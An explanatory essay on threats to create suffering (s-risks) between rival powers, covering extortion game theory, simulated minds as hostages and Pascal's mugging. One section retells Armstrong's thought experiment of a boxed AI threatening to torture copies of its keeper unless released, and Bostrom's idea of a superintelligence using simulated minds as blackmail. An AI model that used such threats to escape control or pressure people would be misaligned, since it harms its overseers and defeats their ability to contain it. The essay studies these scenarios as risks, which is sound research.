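# Threats to create suffering as a worst case of worlds with many rival powers

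## The claim and the terms it uses

Threats to create suffering are a topic in the study of worst-case futures, a small field that draws on ethics, game theory and work on advanced artificial intelligence. The worry is that powerful parties with different goals will bargain by threatening to hurt beings the other side cares about, and that some will carry out their threats. Several writers consider this one of the main ways a future with many independent powers could go very badly. A world under a single controller seems at first to avoid the problem, because the controller has nobody to bargain with.

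Suppose that two powers, the League and the Union, claim the same uninhabited star systems. People in the Union care about the welfare of simulated minds, which run as computer programs and can suffer if some theories of consciousness are right. The League's leaders are indifferent to whether such minds suffer. They announce that unless the Union withdraws its claim, they will run a vast number of simulated minds in constant pain. The League wants only the star systems, and carrying out the threat would take computers away from useful work. The Union must now either give up the systems or gamble that the League is bluffing.

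Here the League is the threatener, the Union is the target, and the simulated minds are the victims. In an ordinary hold-up, the target is also the victim. These victims belong to neither side, own nothing that either side wants, and do not exist until the League carries out its threat. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a simpler version in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), in which Alice threatens to mistreat animals because Bob cares about them and she does not. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would be without Alice.

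### Suffering on a cosmic scale

The usual name for the danger is *s-risk*, short for suffering risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on the problem, uses David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's definition in its *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*: "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" here means significant relative to expected future suffering, counting only suffering that life from Earth may have some control over. Tobias Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) instead requires several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today. He therefore does not count factory farming as an s-risk that has already come about, although it kills some 70 billion land animals a year.

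The two definitions can conflict. A civilisation spread over many galaxies might meet Baumann's definition by using a tiny fraction of its resources to create suffering minds, and still be no worse than we had reason to expect. The relative definition is more useful for comparing one distribution of power with another.

Baumann sorts s-risks by origin. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent, as when wild animals suffer on many planets. In incidental s-risks, suffering is a by-product of something such as cheap production or research, and those responsible do not care enough to use a kinder method. In agential s-risks, someone inflicts the suffering on purpose. Baumann's examples include sadism, hatred, vengeance and threats made in an escalating war.

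Threats fit this last category a little awkwardly. Baumann describes agential s-risks as cases in which an agent wants to cause harm, and the League does not want to, or at least not for its own sake. The Center on Long-Term Risk's wording covers the case better because it requires only that an intelligent being cause the suffering intentionally. The Center adds that parties to a conflict may do so as a tactic even when none of them values the harm. Keeping sadists out of office would therefore reduce the risk from sadism a good deal but the risk from threats much less, since an indifferent party with something to gain can also make threats. Threats also require a target who cares about the suffering, and Baumann remarks in a footnote to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* (2019) that more compassion in the world could even increase agential s-risks.

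### One power or several

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *singleton*, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

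A singleton could be a world dictatorship, which the word tends to suggest, but it could also be a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that no other entity could thwart, or even a self-enforcing moral code that everyone had adopted. It may contain an enormous variety of people and groups with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. It cannot have an independent rival within reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if free space colonies or an alien civilisation were close enough to interfere.

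The term "singleton" covers both a democratic world government and a tyrant. The argument that a single controller would face no threats applies equally to both, so the record of tyrants does not refute it. But the risk of cruelty differs greatly between the two, so anyone who recommends a singleton to prevent threats should explain which kind the world would get.

A *multipolar world* is one in which several independent powers persist and none can overrule the rest. The present world is multipolar. Bostrom thought life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms to states and then to international bodies. Baumann, in *Risk factors for s-risks*, thinks many actors with different goals may well persist for a very long time, and suggests one reason is that it might be very hard for any power to attack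 another across the distances between galaxies.

### Extortion, retaliation and trade

If the Union gives way, it in a sense gets something in return. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes the general point that extortion has the same payoff structure as ordinary bargaining, because two parties negotiate a payment that leaves each better off than a breakdown would. Extortion differs from ordinary bargaining in the baseline from which gains and losses are measured. Baumann uses a "default option" as the baseline, meaning what a party would have done if it had simply pursued its own ends, and he concedes that the notion is vague.

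| | Compared with the default | In the dispute over the star systems |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | Both parties change what they do, and both gain | The League already runs painful simulations for its own research, and the Union pays it to stop |
| Extortion | One party threatens to make the other worse off unless it hands something over; following through usually costs the threatener as well | The League would run the simulations only because the Union had refused |
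| Retaliation | One party acts in a way that harms both, in answer to an uncooperative or harmful act | The Union has sabotaged the League's ships, and the League runs the simulations in reply |

The League could say almost the same thing in the first two cases: "Give us the systems and these minds will not suffer." Whether that is an offer or a threat depends on what the League would have done with its computers if the Union had not existed, and the Union may be unable to find that out. Forethought hopes that a minority who care about digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat them better, but an extortionist would exploit the same concern that makes such a deal possible.

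Sometimes the default is unclear. Baumann's example is a law that punishes people who fail to help in an emergency. Without the law, a perfectly selfish passer-by would walk past a drowning stranger and face no fine. The law threatens to leave him worse off than this default unless he gives up his time, so by the letter of the test it is extortion. Most people still regard such laws as legitimate because they leave the average person better off, and one could as easily call the arrangement a trade in which everybody accepts a duty and gets protection in return. Baumann suggests that what matters may be whether a practice helps or harms the average party, compared with a world that lacks it. That criterion gives a sensible verdict on rescue laws, but it only helps us judge which threats are worth having and doesn't settle which acts count as threats.

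Strategists also distinguish threats by what they demand. A compellent threat is meant to make the target do something, as when the League demands a withdrawal. A deterrent threat is meant to stop the target from doing something, with retaliation to follow if it does. People generally think better of retaliation than of extortion, and Baumann agrees that the prospect of retaliation can keep parties cooperative. He still finds retaliatory threats about as worrying as extortion, understandably, since a simulated mind in pain suffers no less when the League has a grievance.

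### A threat made and a threat carried out

An example in Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* shows the difference between two easily confused harms, the loss from giving in to a threat and the loss when it is carried out. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If Bob pays, Alice ends up with $11,000 and Bob with $9,000, so their total is still $20,000. If Bob refuses and Alice presses the button, she has $9,500 and he has nothing, so $10,500 of their combined money is gone.

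A target that concedes to a threat loses resources. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann treats this loss as a separate problem from the harm done when a threat is executed, meaning that the threatener carries it out after the target refuses or bargaining fails. He proposes making an agent care about some harmless thing so that threats are aimed at that thing, but this addresses only the harm from executed threats. The agent might still give in, and a malicious extortionist might use the resources it gains to become stronger. Forethought points out that people with the correct moral view may be less inclined to threaten others, in which case they could lose most of what they have to extortion even if nobody ever executed a threat.

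Still, the suffering that the League threatens happens only if the League carries out its threat. Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes carrying out a threat as an inefficiency comparable to war, because the threatener uses resources to do the harm and may also face retaliation or legal action. The figures for Alice and Bob understate what is at stake in the star-system case because they cover only two parties and leave out the simulated minds, whose pain affects the bargaining only to the extent that the Union cares about it.

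### Where the claim comes from

In a February 2018 post on surrogate goals, Baumann called agents that threaten harm an important form of agential s-risk. He was more tentative in his typology from the same year, where he mentioned threats of worst-case outcomes as one possibility in an escalating war and warned that all the typology's scenarios together might account for only a small fraction of s-risks.

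Clifton's agenda, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in January 2020, connected the subject to the study of war. It classed extortion and other compellent threats as cooperation failures, meaning interactions that waste value on a potentially catastrophic scale, and remarked in passing that a single dominant actor looks safer at first sight. In presenting the agenda, the Center wrote that strategic threats against altruistic values, whether by powerful AI agents or by humans with AI assistance, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so an unlikely event can still rank high. The Center gave no figures. Its own *Beginner's guide* acknowledges general reasons to think s-risks very improbable: there is no direct empirical evidence for them, and most agents would want to use the future for something other than creating suffering.

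By August 2025 the idea had become part of a broader debate about how good the future might be. MacAskill and Moorhouse had argued that groups with different values could gain a great deal by trading, but warned that threats might undo much of that gain. They also said they had not looked deeply into the matter and that public writing on it is very limited, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely.

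These works are not independent of one another. Clifton cites Baumann, and MacAskill and Moorhouse list him in their bibliography. The Center on Long-Term Risk published both Clifton's agenda and Baumann's post on surrogate goals. The agreement among these works shows that a handful of people who have thought about the problem take it seriously, but little more.

### The argument in steps

Put together, these writings suggest an argument about how many powers the world should have:

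1. Under a singleton, one agency decides how everybody fares. If it is cruel, no outside power can stop it and nobody can leave.
2. Where several powers divide the world, a cruel ruler holds only part of it, and the others may be able to restrain that ruler. Cruelty everywhere at once becomes less likely.
3. Powers that want different things can threaten one another, and where one of them cares about the welfare of others, a rival can threaten to make those others suffer.
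4. Some threateners will carry out their threats.
5. A singleton has no rival, so suffering from threats between powers is a cost that only a divided world bears.

Bostrom supports the opening premise, writing that with a singleton, "All the eggs are in one basket." He also lists the pressures a bad state faces while other states exist: competitors may overtake it, neighbours may invade, its people may emigrate, and better societies elsewhere may inspire reform.

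Dividing power makes it much less likely that the whole world will fall under cruel rule, but does not by itself reduce the share of the world that one should expect to be under such rule. Suppose, for illustration, that any ruler has a one-in-ten chance of being cruel. If the world is split equally among ten rulers whose characters are independent, rather than held by one, the chance that all of it is under cruel rule falls from one in ten to one in ten billion. The chance that at least some of it is rises from 10 to about 65 per cent, and the expected share remains a tenth. To reduce that share, the powers must restrain one another, which is harder if each has strong defences.

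Dividing power also doesn't separate the risk of cruelty from the risk of threats. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and his co-authors consider a lasting multipolar world in which fanatics permanently hold a non-trivial part of the universe. They expect fanatics to be more willing than others to use hostile bargaining tactics. If dividing power confines a fanatical ruler to a tenth of the world, the rulers of the other nine tenths must still bargain with that ruler. So the premises could all be true and still not settle which world is worse. That depends on whether rival powers would cause more suffering by carrying out their threats than dividing power would prevent by limiting cruelty.

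## How a threat to harm victims gains concessions

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann models a threat as a game with three moves. The threatener first decides whether to make a threat and how large to make it. The target then concedes or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener either carries out the threat or backs down. The essay *Extortion and trade negotiations* draws much the same sequence as a tree and sets out how the parties must rank the outcomes. The extorter must prefer the target's surrender to every other outcome, and the target must find surrendering worse than never being threatened. Carrying out the threat must leave the extorter worse off than either backing down or never making the threat.

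The dispute over the star systems fits this pattern, so whether the threat works depends on what the Union expects the League to do if the Union refuses. At that point, the League would only lose by carrying out the threat.

### What makes a target concede

Let D be the cost of conceding, H the loss to the target if the threatener carries out the threat, and p the target's estimate of the chance that a refusal will lead to execution. A target that wants to keep its expected loss low concedes when

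D < p × H

In Baumann's button example, Alice demands $1,000 and Bob stands to lose $10,000, so he should pay if he thinks the chance that she will press the button is above 10 per cent, even if he believes she is very probably bluffing. Einer Elhauge's law article on coerced agreements, *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (2016), gives a more extreme example. Someone holds a gun to your head and demands that you modify a contract, and you correctly judge that there is only a 1 per cent chance they will shoot. You would probably still agree, because a 1 per cent risk of death is worse than an unfavourable contract.

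The inequality assumes that the target will be safe if it concedes, but it might not be. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his 1966 book on military coercion, the economist Thomas Schelling points out that a threat needs an assurance that the harm will not follow if the target complies. If the target thinks there is a chance q of harm even after it concedes, the condition becomes roughly D < (p − q) × H. Suppose the Union puts the chance of the painful simulations at 30 per cent if it refuses and 25 per cent if it withdraws. Withdrawing then reduces the risk by only five percentage points, which may not be worth giving up several star systems.

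For the same reason, a sadist would have trouble extorting anyone. Schelling writes that if our opponent's pain were our greatest delight, we would simply hurt him. Coercion can work when the threatener values the target's compliance much more than the target's pain, and the target would rather comply than suffer.

It is less obvious why p should be above zero at all. Once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and brings her nothing, so if Bob reasons backwards from her last move, he should expect her not to press it. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) models a threatener who cannot bind itself in advance and can carry out the threat only once, and finds that the threat cannot extract any money if carrying it out is costly.

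Real threateners have ways around this. Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, lists four: a threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it will lose if it backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or be irrational or appear so. Elhauge adds that a threatener can deliver the harm in stages. A loan shark who cuts off one finger gains nothing from that finger, but the debtor now has good reason to believe that others will follow. Alice's threat can also work even if Bob doubts it, since a 10 per cent chance that she will carry it out is enough to make paying worthwhile for him.

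### When a threat is worth making

Alice gains $1,000 if Bob pays and loses $500 if he refuses and she presses the button. If she always presses after a refusal, she comes out ahead on average when the chance that Bob pays is above one in three. If she sometimes backs down, her expected losses are smaller, but Bob will be less willing to pay if he knows this. Baumann also notes that making threats can require preparation or damage the threatener's reputation. When these burdens are large, extortion is less attractive, though they could also lead those who still try it to make bigger threats and demands.

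Baumann condenses all this into three ratios in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, and thinks extortion works well only when all three favour the threatener:

- What the threatener stands to gain, divided by what it stands to lose, should be above 1. For Alice this is $1,000 / $500, or 2.
- What the target loses by giving in, divided by the further loss if it refuses and the threatener follows through, should be below 1. Paying costs Bob $1,000, and execution would cost him $9,000 more than that, so the ratio is about 0.11.
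- The harm to the target, divided by the cost to the threatener, should be above 1. Here it is $10,000 / $500, or 20.

Baumann offers these cut-offs as rules of thumb, but the first two have a natural meaning. When the first ratio is 1, Alice breaks even if Bob gives in half the time. When the second ratio is 1, Bob is indifferent between giving in and refusing if he thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice will press the button.

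The table compares Baumann's variations on the example with the original. The last two columns give the probabilities at which each party's choice changes, assuming Alice and Bob always follow through.

| Version | Alice's gain / her loss | Bob's cost of paying / his further loss | Harm to Bob / cost to Alice | Bob should pay if the chance of execution exceeds | Alice profits if the chance of payment exceeds |
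|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.11 | 20 | 10% | 33% |
| Button costs Alice $5,000 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 2 | 10% | 83% |
| Button costs Alice all her money | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1 | 10% | 91% |
| Demand of $10 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.1% | 98% |
| Demand of $9,000 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 90% | 5% |
| Bob has a counterthreat | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 9% | 71% |

The two rows with a changed demand show the threatener's dilemma. Bob would almost certainly hand over $10 to save $10,000, but Alice would be risking $500 for $10. A demand for $9,000 offers Alice a large gain, but Bob would lose only $1,000 more by refusing than by paying. Baumann's first two conditions require Alice to demand more than the $500 it would cost her to carry out the threat and less than $5,000, half of what Bob stands to lose. The harm-to-cost ratio determines how wide this range is, so ways of causing great harm at little cost are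 very useful to an extortionist.

### What a counterthreat changes

In another version, Bob has a button too. It destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and costs him $1,000, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Baumann calculates that this is equivalent to Bob having no button and Alice's button destroying $2,500 of her own money and $11,000 of his. (This requires letting Bob go into debt.) The harm-to-cost ratio falls from 20 ($10,000 / $500) to 4.4 ($11,000 / $2,500).

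A ratio of 4.4 still favours Alice, but her threat no longer works because she now has five times as much to lose, which lowers her gain-to-loss ratio from 2 to 0.4. Baumann explains the Cold War in the same way. Either superpower could have done the other enormous harm at a small cost in weapons, but "give us money or we drop a nuclear bomb on you" made little sense when the other side could retaliate in kind.

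Alice can still extort Bob despite his counterthreat if she demands more. A demand of $3,000 would meet all three of Baumann's conditions even with Bob's button in place, because her possible gain would again exceed her possible loss and Bob would still lose far more by refusing than by paying. The button narrows the range of workable demands from $500–$5,000 to $2,500–$5,500, so a weak counterthreat may only rule out small demands. To rule out every demand, Bob's button would have to destroy $5,000 of Alice's money rather than $2,000.

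Bob's button raises the same doubt as Alice's, because by the time he would press it he has already lost his $10,000, and pressing it costs him another $1,000. Baumann thinks people find it psychologically easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion. This is plausible for humans, but he does not claim it holds for every kind of agent.

### Why the victims can be third parties

The target need not be the one who gets hurt, because H is the loss as the target sees it, and people count harm to others among their losses. Schelling writes that "The power to hurt is bargaining power", and that to use it one must know what an adversary treasures. He retells Herodotus's story of Hippias, the tyrant of Athens, who was besieged in the Acropolis with plenty of food and drink. The besiegers would probably have given up and gone home, but they caught the defenders' children being smuggled out of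 the country. To get the children back, the defenders agreed to leave Attica within five days, even though they still had their walls and supplies.

The victims need not be relatives, or even on the target's side. In an example from *On the Moral Objection to Coercion* (White 2017), a man tries to get a date by threatening to destroy the only copy of his own book manuscript. He is the one who would be harmed, and the threat could work only because the other person does not want to see him ruin his career. White argues that a coercer wrongly makes the target responsible for ensuring that the coercer does what he ought to do anyway. In the star-system dispute, the League's threat leaves it up to the Union whether the League torments anybody. A conscientious government may feel that burden heavily, even though the League has no right to impose it.

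Baumann's terms also fit Forethought's case, in which Alice threatens to mistreat animals that only Bob cares about. Suppose Bob would pay $2 to spare one animal, and mistreating one costs Alice ten cents. A threat against 5,000 animals then has the same payoffs as the button, because carrying it out would do $10,000 of harm by Bob's valuation and cost Alice $500. If she demands $1,000, he should again pay when he thinks she is more than 10 per cent likely to carry out the threat.

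If Bob cared twice as much about each animal, the harm-to-cost ratio would double to 40, and he should pay at anything above 5 per cent. If he cared nothing for animals, H would be zero and Alice would have no threat to make. Schelling compares this to a driver trying to bluff his way through an intersection, which will not work against an unmanned vehicle. Compassion thus exposes a target to a kind of threat that would not work on an indifferent one, though Alice could still threaten the indifferent target's money or territory.

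A threat to others Bob cares about can also do more harm, by his reckoning, than a threat to his own property. Alice's button can never cost Bob more than the $10,000 he owns. A threat against 50,000 animals costs her $5,000 and does $100,000 of harm by his reckoning, ten times his entire wealth, so he might rationally give up everything he has to prevent it. A threatener could do far more harm still by creating vast numbers of simulated victims. Enlarging the threat leaves the ratio of harm to cost the same but raises the amount Alice loses if Bob refuses, which gives her some reason to limit its size. Baumann therefore doubts that threateners would always choose the largest threat available, but he leaves the optimal size as an open question.

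Bob has few good ways to respond. He can't threaten to mistreat animals in return, because Alice wouldn't mind, so he has to find something she values to threaten instead. He may also be less willing than she is to hurt anyone. If he has spent years trying to persuade others to share his concern for animals, he would struggle to keep it secret.

On the other hand, persuading others to share one's values might protect against such threats. Baumann suggests that if many powerful agents care about the same thing, they may be able to punish anyone who threatens it, and a would-be extortionist may care about it too. Rare values would then be the most exposed, because only the target would object to a threat against them. Baumann considers this only a weak argument for spreading one's values, since threatening them becomes more worthwhile as they spread.

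A good target must care about the victims and also have something it can hand over. In one of Baumann's variations, Bob has a doctorate instead of money, and Alice's button would annul the degree and wipe his memory of it. Bob would suffer a serious loss, but he cannot give the doctorate to Alice, so she has nothing to demand. The parties most exposed to threats against others are therefore those that care about many others and have wealth, territory or power that a rival could use.

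### Why an indifferent party would cause suffering

An amoral agent may seem to have no reason to make anybody suffer. If people or animals were in its way, it would rather remove them than hurt them. Causing suffering on purpose would seem to require malice, and it would be odd for an indifferent agent to feel malice towards helpless beings.

This is right about an agent acting alone. Schelling agrees that inflicting suffering "gains nothing and saves nothing directly". He thinks its only purpose, apart from sport or revenge, can be to influence somebody's behaviour. In bargaining, it can serve that purpose. The League has no interest in pain for its own sake, but it gains a reason to threaten pain once it learns that the Union would give up star systems to prevent it. If the Union cared about the colour of the League's computers instead, the League would threaten to repaint them. The motive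 comes from the target's values, so examining the League's values on their own would not reveal it.

A threatener who is indifferent to the victims also loses less by carrying out the threat. If Alice were fond of animals, mistreating them would distress her, and counting that distress as a cost would lower the harm-to-cost ratio, whereas an amoral agent only has to pay for the materials.

The objection still has some force against the last step, carrying out the threat. Bargaining gives an indifferent agent a reason to threaten suffering but a weaker reason to cause it, because once the target refuses, there is no concession left to win from that target. If no one would ever make another threat, and nothing bound the agent to follow through, it would drop the matter. But bargaining can fail in ways that still lead the agent to carry out the threat, and the most familiar reason is that others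 are watching.

### Who is watching

The essay *Extortion beats brinksmanship but the audience matters* considers one extorter with twenty targets. If one target refuses, the extorter can hurt that one to make the other nineteen comply. With Baumann's figures, Alice would spend $500 to press the button and could then collect $19,000 from the others, so she might even hope for one refusal. Convincingly swearing never to give in would not protect a target, because Alice would be harming him to influence the others.

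Economists have modelled the same incentive. Ernesto Dal Bó and his co-authors describe a corrupt judge who faces a series of defendants and gives undeservedly harsh sentences to those who refuse to pay a bribe. Each such sentence helps build a reputation for carrying out threats, which the judge can use against the next defendant. Schelling similarly argues that the bombing of Hiroshima harmed some people to influence others. He says its political target was the survivors in Tokyo, not the dead or the factories they had worked in.

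Reputation can also favour the target. Suppose Bob is rich and conspicuous, and many people own buttons like Alice's. If he pays her $1,000, the others learn that he gives in to threats. If he then met nine more demands of the same size, he would lose his whole $10,000, as much as Alice's button could destroy, so he might do better to refuse even if he were certain that she would press it. Baumann applies this reasoning to terrorists who demand $1 million for a captured American journalist. The United States might value the journalist's life at far more than that and still have good reason not to pay, because a ransom would make the terrorists more powerful and encourage other groups to take hostages. The extorters in such a case also gain less from carrying out the threat, because they have no series of other targets to impress.

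Making threats can also damage a threatener's reputation as a trading partner. It shows a willingness to be highly uncooperative, and others may respond by refusing to deal. The essay on brinksmanship finds this decisive for negotiators who wreck deals to get better terms, because people with a choice of partners will go elsewhere, but an extorter's targets don't have that choice. Baumann mentions that mafia members and school bullies may gain respect by following through on threats. He still expects the effects on reputation to be bad for the threatener in most cases, though he says this is far from clear.

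The balance of these effects depends on how many parties are on each side. Reputation favours the extorter when there is one extorter and many targets, and the target when there are many extorters and one target. The essay finds no best strategy for two rivals with no audience of comparable power, such as the Cold War superpowers. When there are many extorters and many targets, every extorter wants to look serious and every target wants to look stubborn. Several patterns of behaviour could then be stable, and whether an extorter attacks a given target may have nothing to do with that target.

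## Simulated minds as hostages

The besiegers of the Acropolis had to capture the defenders' children before they could use them to bargain. A power that could simulate minds could instead create its victims and run them on its own machines, behind its own defences. The Union might therefore guard every citizen and every border and still be exposed to the League's threat.

The target's population would not limit the number of victims either. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, and that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. If they are right and the League's computers can run a billion minds at a thousand times human speed, one year of operation would contain a trillion years of experience.

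The assumption about speed is open to question. In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen examines two accounts of what makes an experience feel long. He doesn't find it plausible on either account that felt duration in itself changes how much a pain matters to the one who feels it. If he is right, speeding up a mind may add much less to a threat than the thousandfold figure suggests, and the League would have to run more minds instead.

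Simulated hostages are also easy to hide. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could create, imprison and mistreat digital minds invisibly inside a computer. Secrecy makes rescue harder, but it also hinders a threatener, who needs the target to believe that the victims are real. The League could never release its hostages the way a kidnapper can, because after a withdrawal it would still have its computers and could make the same threat the following week.

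### Blackmail and mind crime

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that a machine far more capable than humans might threaten to mistreat sentient simulations, or commit itself to rewarding them, to influence agents outside it. He gives the idea a single sentence, at the end of a passage on what he calls *mind crime*. A reading-group guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 12*, lists blackmail under "other reasons" for simulating creatures that matter morally. The main example is an AI that simulates humans to learn about their psychology and then destroys them.

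Mind crime is a broader concept than hostage-taking, and most of it does not involve bargaining. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes several ways it could happen by accident. An AI trying to predict people accurately might build models so detailed that the models were themselves people. One of its efficient subsystems might happen to be conscious, or it might create and delete conscious models of its own possible successors. Since an AI could consider many possibilities for each living human, the models might far outnumber the human population.

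An AI that ruled alone could commit mind crime by accident while working out something as mundane as how people read the instructions on an oven, and it would have no reason to tell anybody. In Baumann's classification, such cases are incidental s-risks, and they could arise under a singleton as well as among rivals. Blackmail works only if an outside party learns about the simulations and cares about them, so it is the only one of these risks that is clearly a drawback of dividing power.

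### The keeper and the copies

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong described a version of the threat in a thought experiment called *The AI in a box boxes you*. An AI confined to a sealed computer can only exchange text with its keeper. It tells him that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. If he replies that he doesn't care about copies, the AI says it will place each one in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago and torture those that refuse to release it, and asks how certain he is that he is the original.

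The AI's question gives even a selfish keeper something to fear, because he may be one of the victims himself. The philosopher Adam Elga, whose work *Superintelligence 12* recommends on this point, imagines a Dr Evil who learns that somebody has made a duplicate of him and will torture it unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga argues that Dr Evil should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and so should surrender. By the same reasoning, Armstrong's keeper should put the chance that he is the original at less than one in a million.

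The threat would be hard to carry out, however. The AI must have enough computing power inside the box to run the copies, and it must have learned enough about the keeper from typed conversation to make copies that cannot tell themselves from him. The keeper can also switch the AI off. If he reliably does that whenever he hears such a threat, an AI able to simulate him accurately would foresee this and not make one.

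The League has no keeper, and the Union cannot switch it off. But to make the Union's leaders doubt who they are, the League would have to reproduce them and their surroundings convincingly. It would be simpler to threaten minds that resemble nobody in particular and rely on the Union's compassion.

### What the target has to believe

The threat can influence the Union only if its leaders think four claims might be true. The table uses invented figures for a threat against a million minds. Each probability assumes that the claims above it are true.

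| Claim | Probability | Expected number of minds at stake |
|---|---|---|
| The League will run the simulations if the Union refuses | 50% | 500,000 |
| The simulated minds are conscious | 20% | 100,000 |
| If conscious, they will suffer | 50% | 50,000 |
| Withdrawing will spare them | 60% | 30,000 |

The product is 3 per cent. A target that simply multiplies probability by numbers would give a threat against a million simulated minds the same weight as a certain harm to 30,000. But copies of one program are presumably either all conscious or all unconscious, so on these figures withdrawing has a 3 per cent chance of sparing all the minds and a 97 per cent chance of sparing nobody.

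The League could try to remove the doubt about its ability by letting the Union's experts examine its machines. But to prove that it can make minds suffer, it might have to make some suffer before anyone had refused the threat. The Union might also prefer not to look, since proof would only put it under more pressure.

Doubt about consciousness is harder to remove. A recording of simulated people begging for mercy would prove little, because a program can produce such words without feeling anything. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) discusses how to tell whether one particular AI system under development has become conscious, and looks for the answer in structure and function instead of behaviour. The Union would therefore want to see the code, and would then need a theory of consciousness to interpret it. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) points out that the same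 system can count as conscious under one theory and unconscious under another. Some of the objections that *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) classifies would rule out consciousness in anything that runs on digital hardware. If one of those objections is correct, the League could not cause suffering by running simulations on such hardware, however many minds it simulated.

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, tried to quantify this disagreement. Their model combines 13 views of consciousness, weighted by how plausible a small group of experts found each, and draws on 206 indicators, such as whether a system represents itself. They found that the evidence is against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but it is not decisive and is much weaker than the evidence against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple early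 chatbot. They also found strong evidence for consciousness in chickens and very strong evidence for it in humans. They urge particular caution about the probabilities themselves.

Their verdict on language models is only loosely relevant to the League, which would build whatever kind of mind was most likely to persuade the Union. An obvious candidate is a detailed emulation of a human brain, which Bostrom and Shulman think would be conscious if it were faithful enough. Even an emulation would not convince everyone, since one indicator in the model is whether a system is made of carbon-based molecules, and some theories treat living neurons as strong evidence of consciousness. *Artificial Persons* (2026) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who expects that society will never know whether AI systems are conscious.

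According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a conscious system would not suffer if it had no model of itself or if none of its experiences felt bad. It is therefore seriously uncertain whether a mind created by accident would suffer. A threatener would deliberately include whatever suffering requires, though it might instead fake the suffering. If the Union cannot tell a suffering mind from a good imitation, the imitation would serve the League just as well. Poor verification weakens the threat and gives the League less reason to create real victims.

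The Union must also believe that withdrawing would help. It could watch the League wipe one data centre and still not know whether another held copies.

Whether the Union concedes depends on whether it believes the simulated minds can feel, but its belief has no effect on whether they can. If it wrongly believes they can, it may give up star systems to protect programs that feel nothing. If it wrongly believes they can't, it will refuse too readily, and minds that can feel will suffer when the League carries out its threat.

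### When more victims outweigh more doubt

Suppose the Union would withdraw to save 100,000 minds from certain torment. At 3 per cent, a threat against a million minds falls short, because the expected number of victims is only 30,000. But the League can announce a larger number at no cost, since it pays for the simulations only if the Union refuses and the League carries out the threat. If the Union's probabilities stay the same, a threat against 3.4 million minds is enough.

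Philosophers call an extreme form of this move Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced it in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. A short formula generates the number, but writing it out would take far more material than the known universe contains. Yudkowsky worried about a reasoner that gives a hypothesis less credence the longer the program needed to describe it. Adding a few symbols to the formula lowers the credence a little but vastly increases the number of victims, so the threat comes to outweigh everything else the reasoner cares about.

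In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger has forgotten his gun, so he has to offer benefits instead of making threats. He promises to repay the ten livres in Pascal's wallet many times over. Pascal thinks there may be one chance in a thousand of getting back 100 livres, but a much smaller chance of getting 20,000, because he doubts that the mugger has that much. The mugger then claims magical powers to grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion, and values his ten livres at one happy day. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so Pascal can expect 100 days in return for one. He finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

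The dialogue shows which assumptions make Pascal vulnerable, though it offers no solution. He holds that 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, sets no upper limit on their total value, and makes no allowance for risk. A target that reasons about torment this way is open to the same trick.

The Union can raise the same kind of doubt that Pascal first had about the 20,000 livres. The League needs hardware and energy to run its victims, and the Union can estimate how much it has. If the League could run at most two million minds, threatening ten million adds nothing. A bluffer can also name any figure, so a very large one is some evidence of a bluff. Both considerations lower the first probability in the table as the threat grows, but they don't affect the second and third, since a program is no less likely to be conscious because the League plans to run more copies of it. The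 League can therefore outweigh doubts about consciousness by threatening more minds, up to the number its hardware can run.

A target might refuse to base its decision on numbers at all. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objects that if he took such threats seriously, anyone could control him by making "a few unfounded assertions involving big enough numbers". *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* formalizes this refusal by requiring the probability of any event multiplied by its value to stay below a fixed limit.

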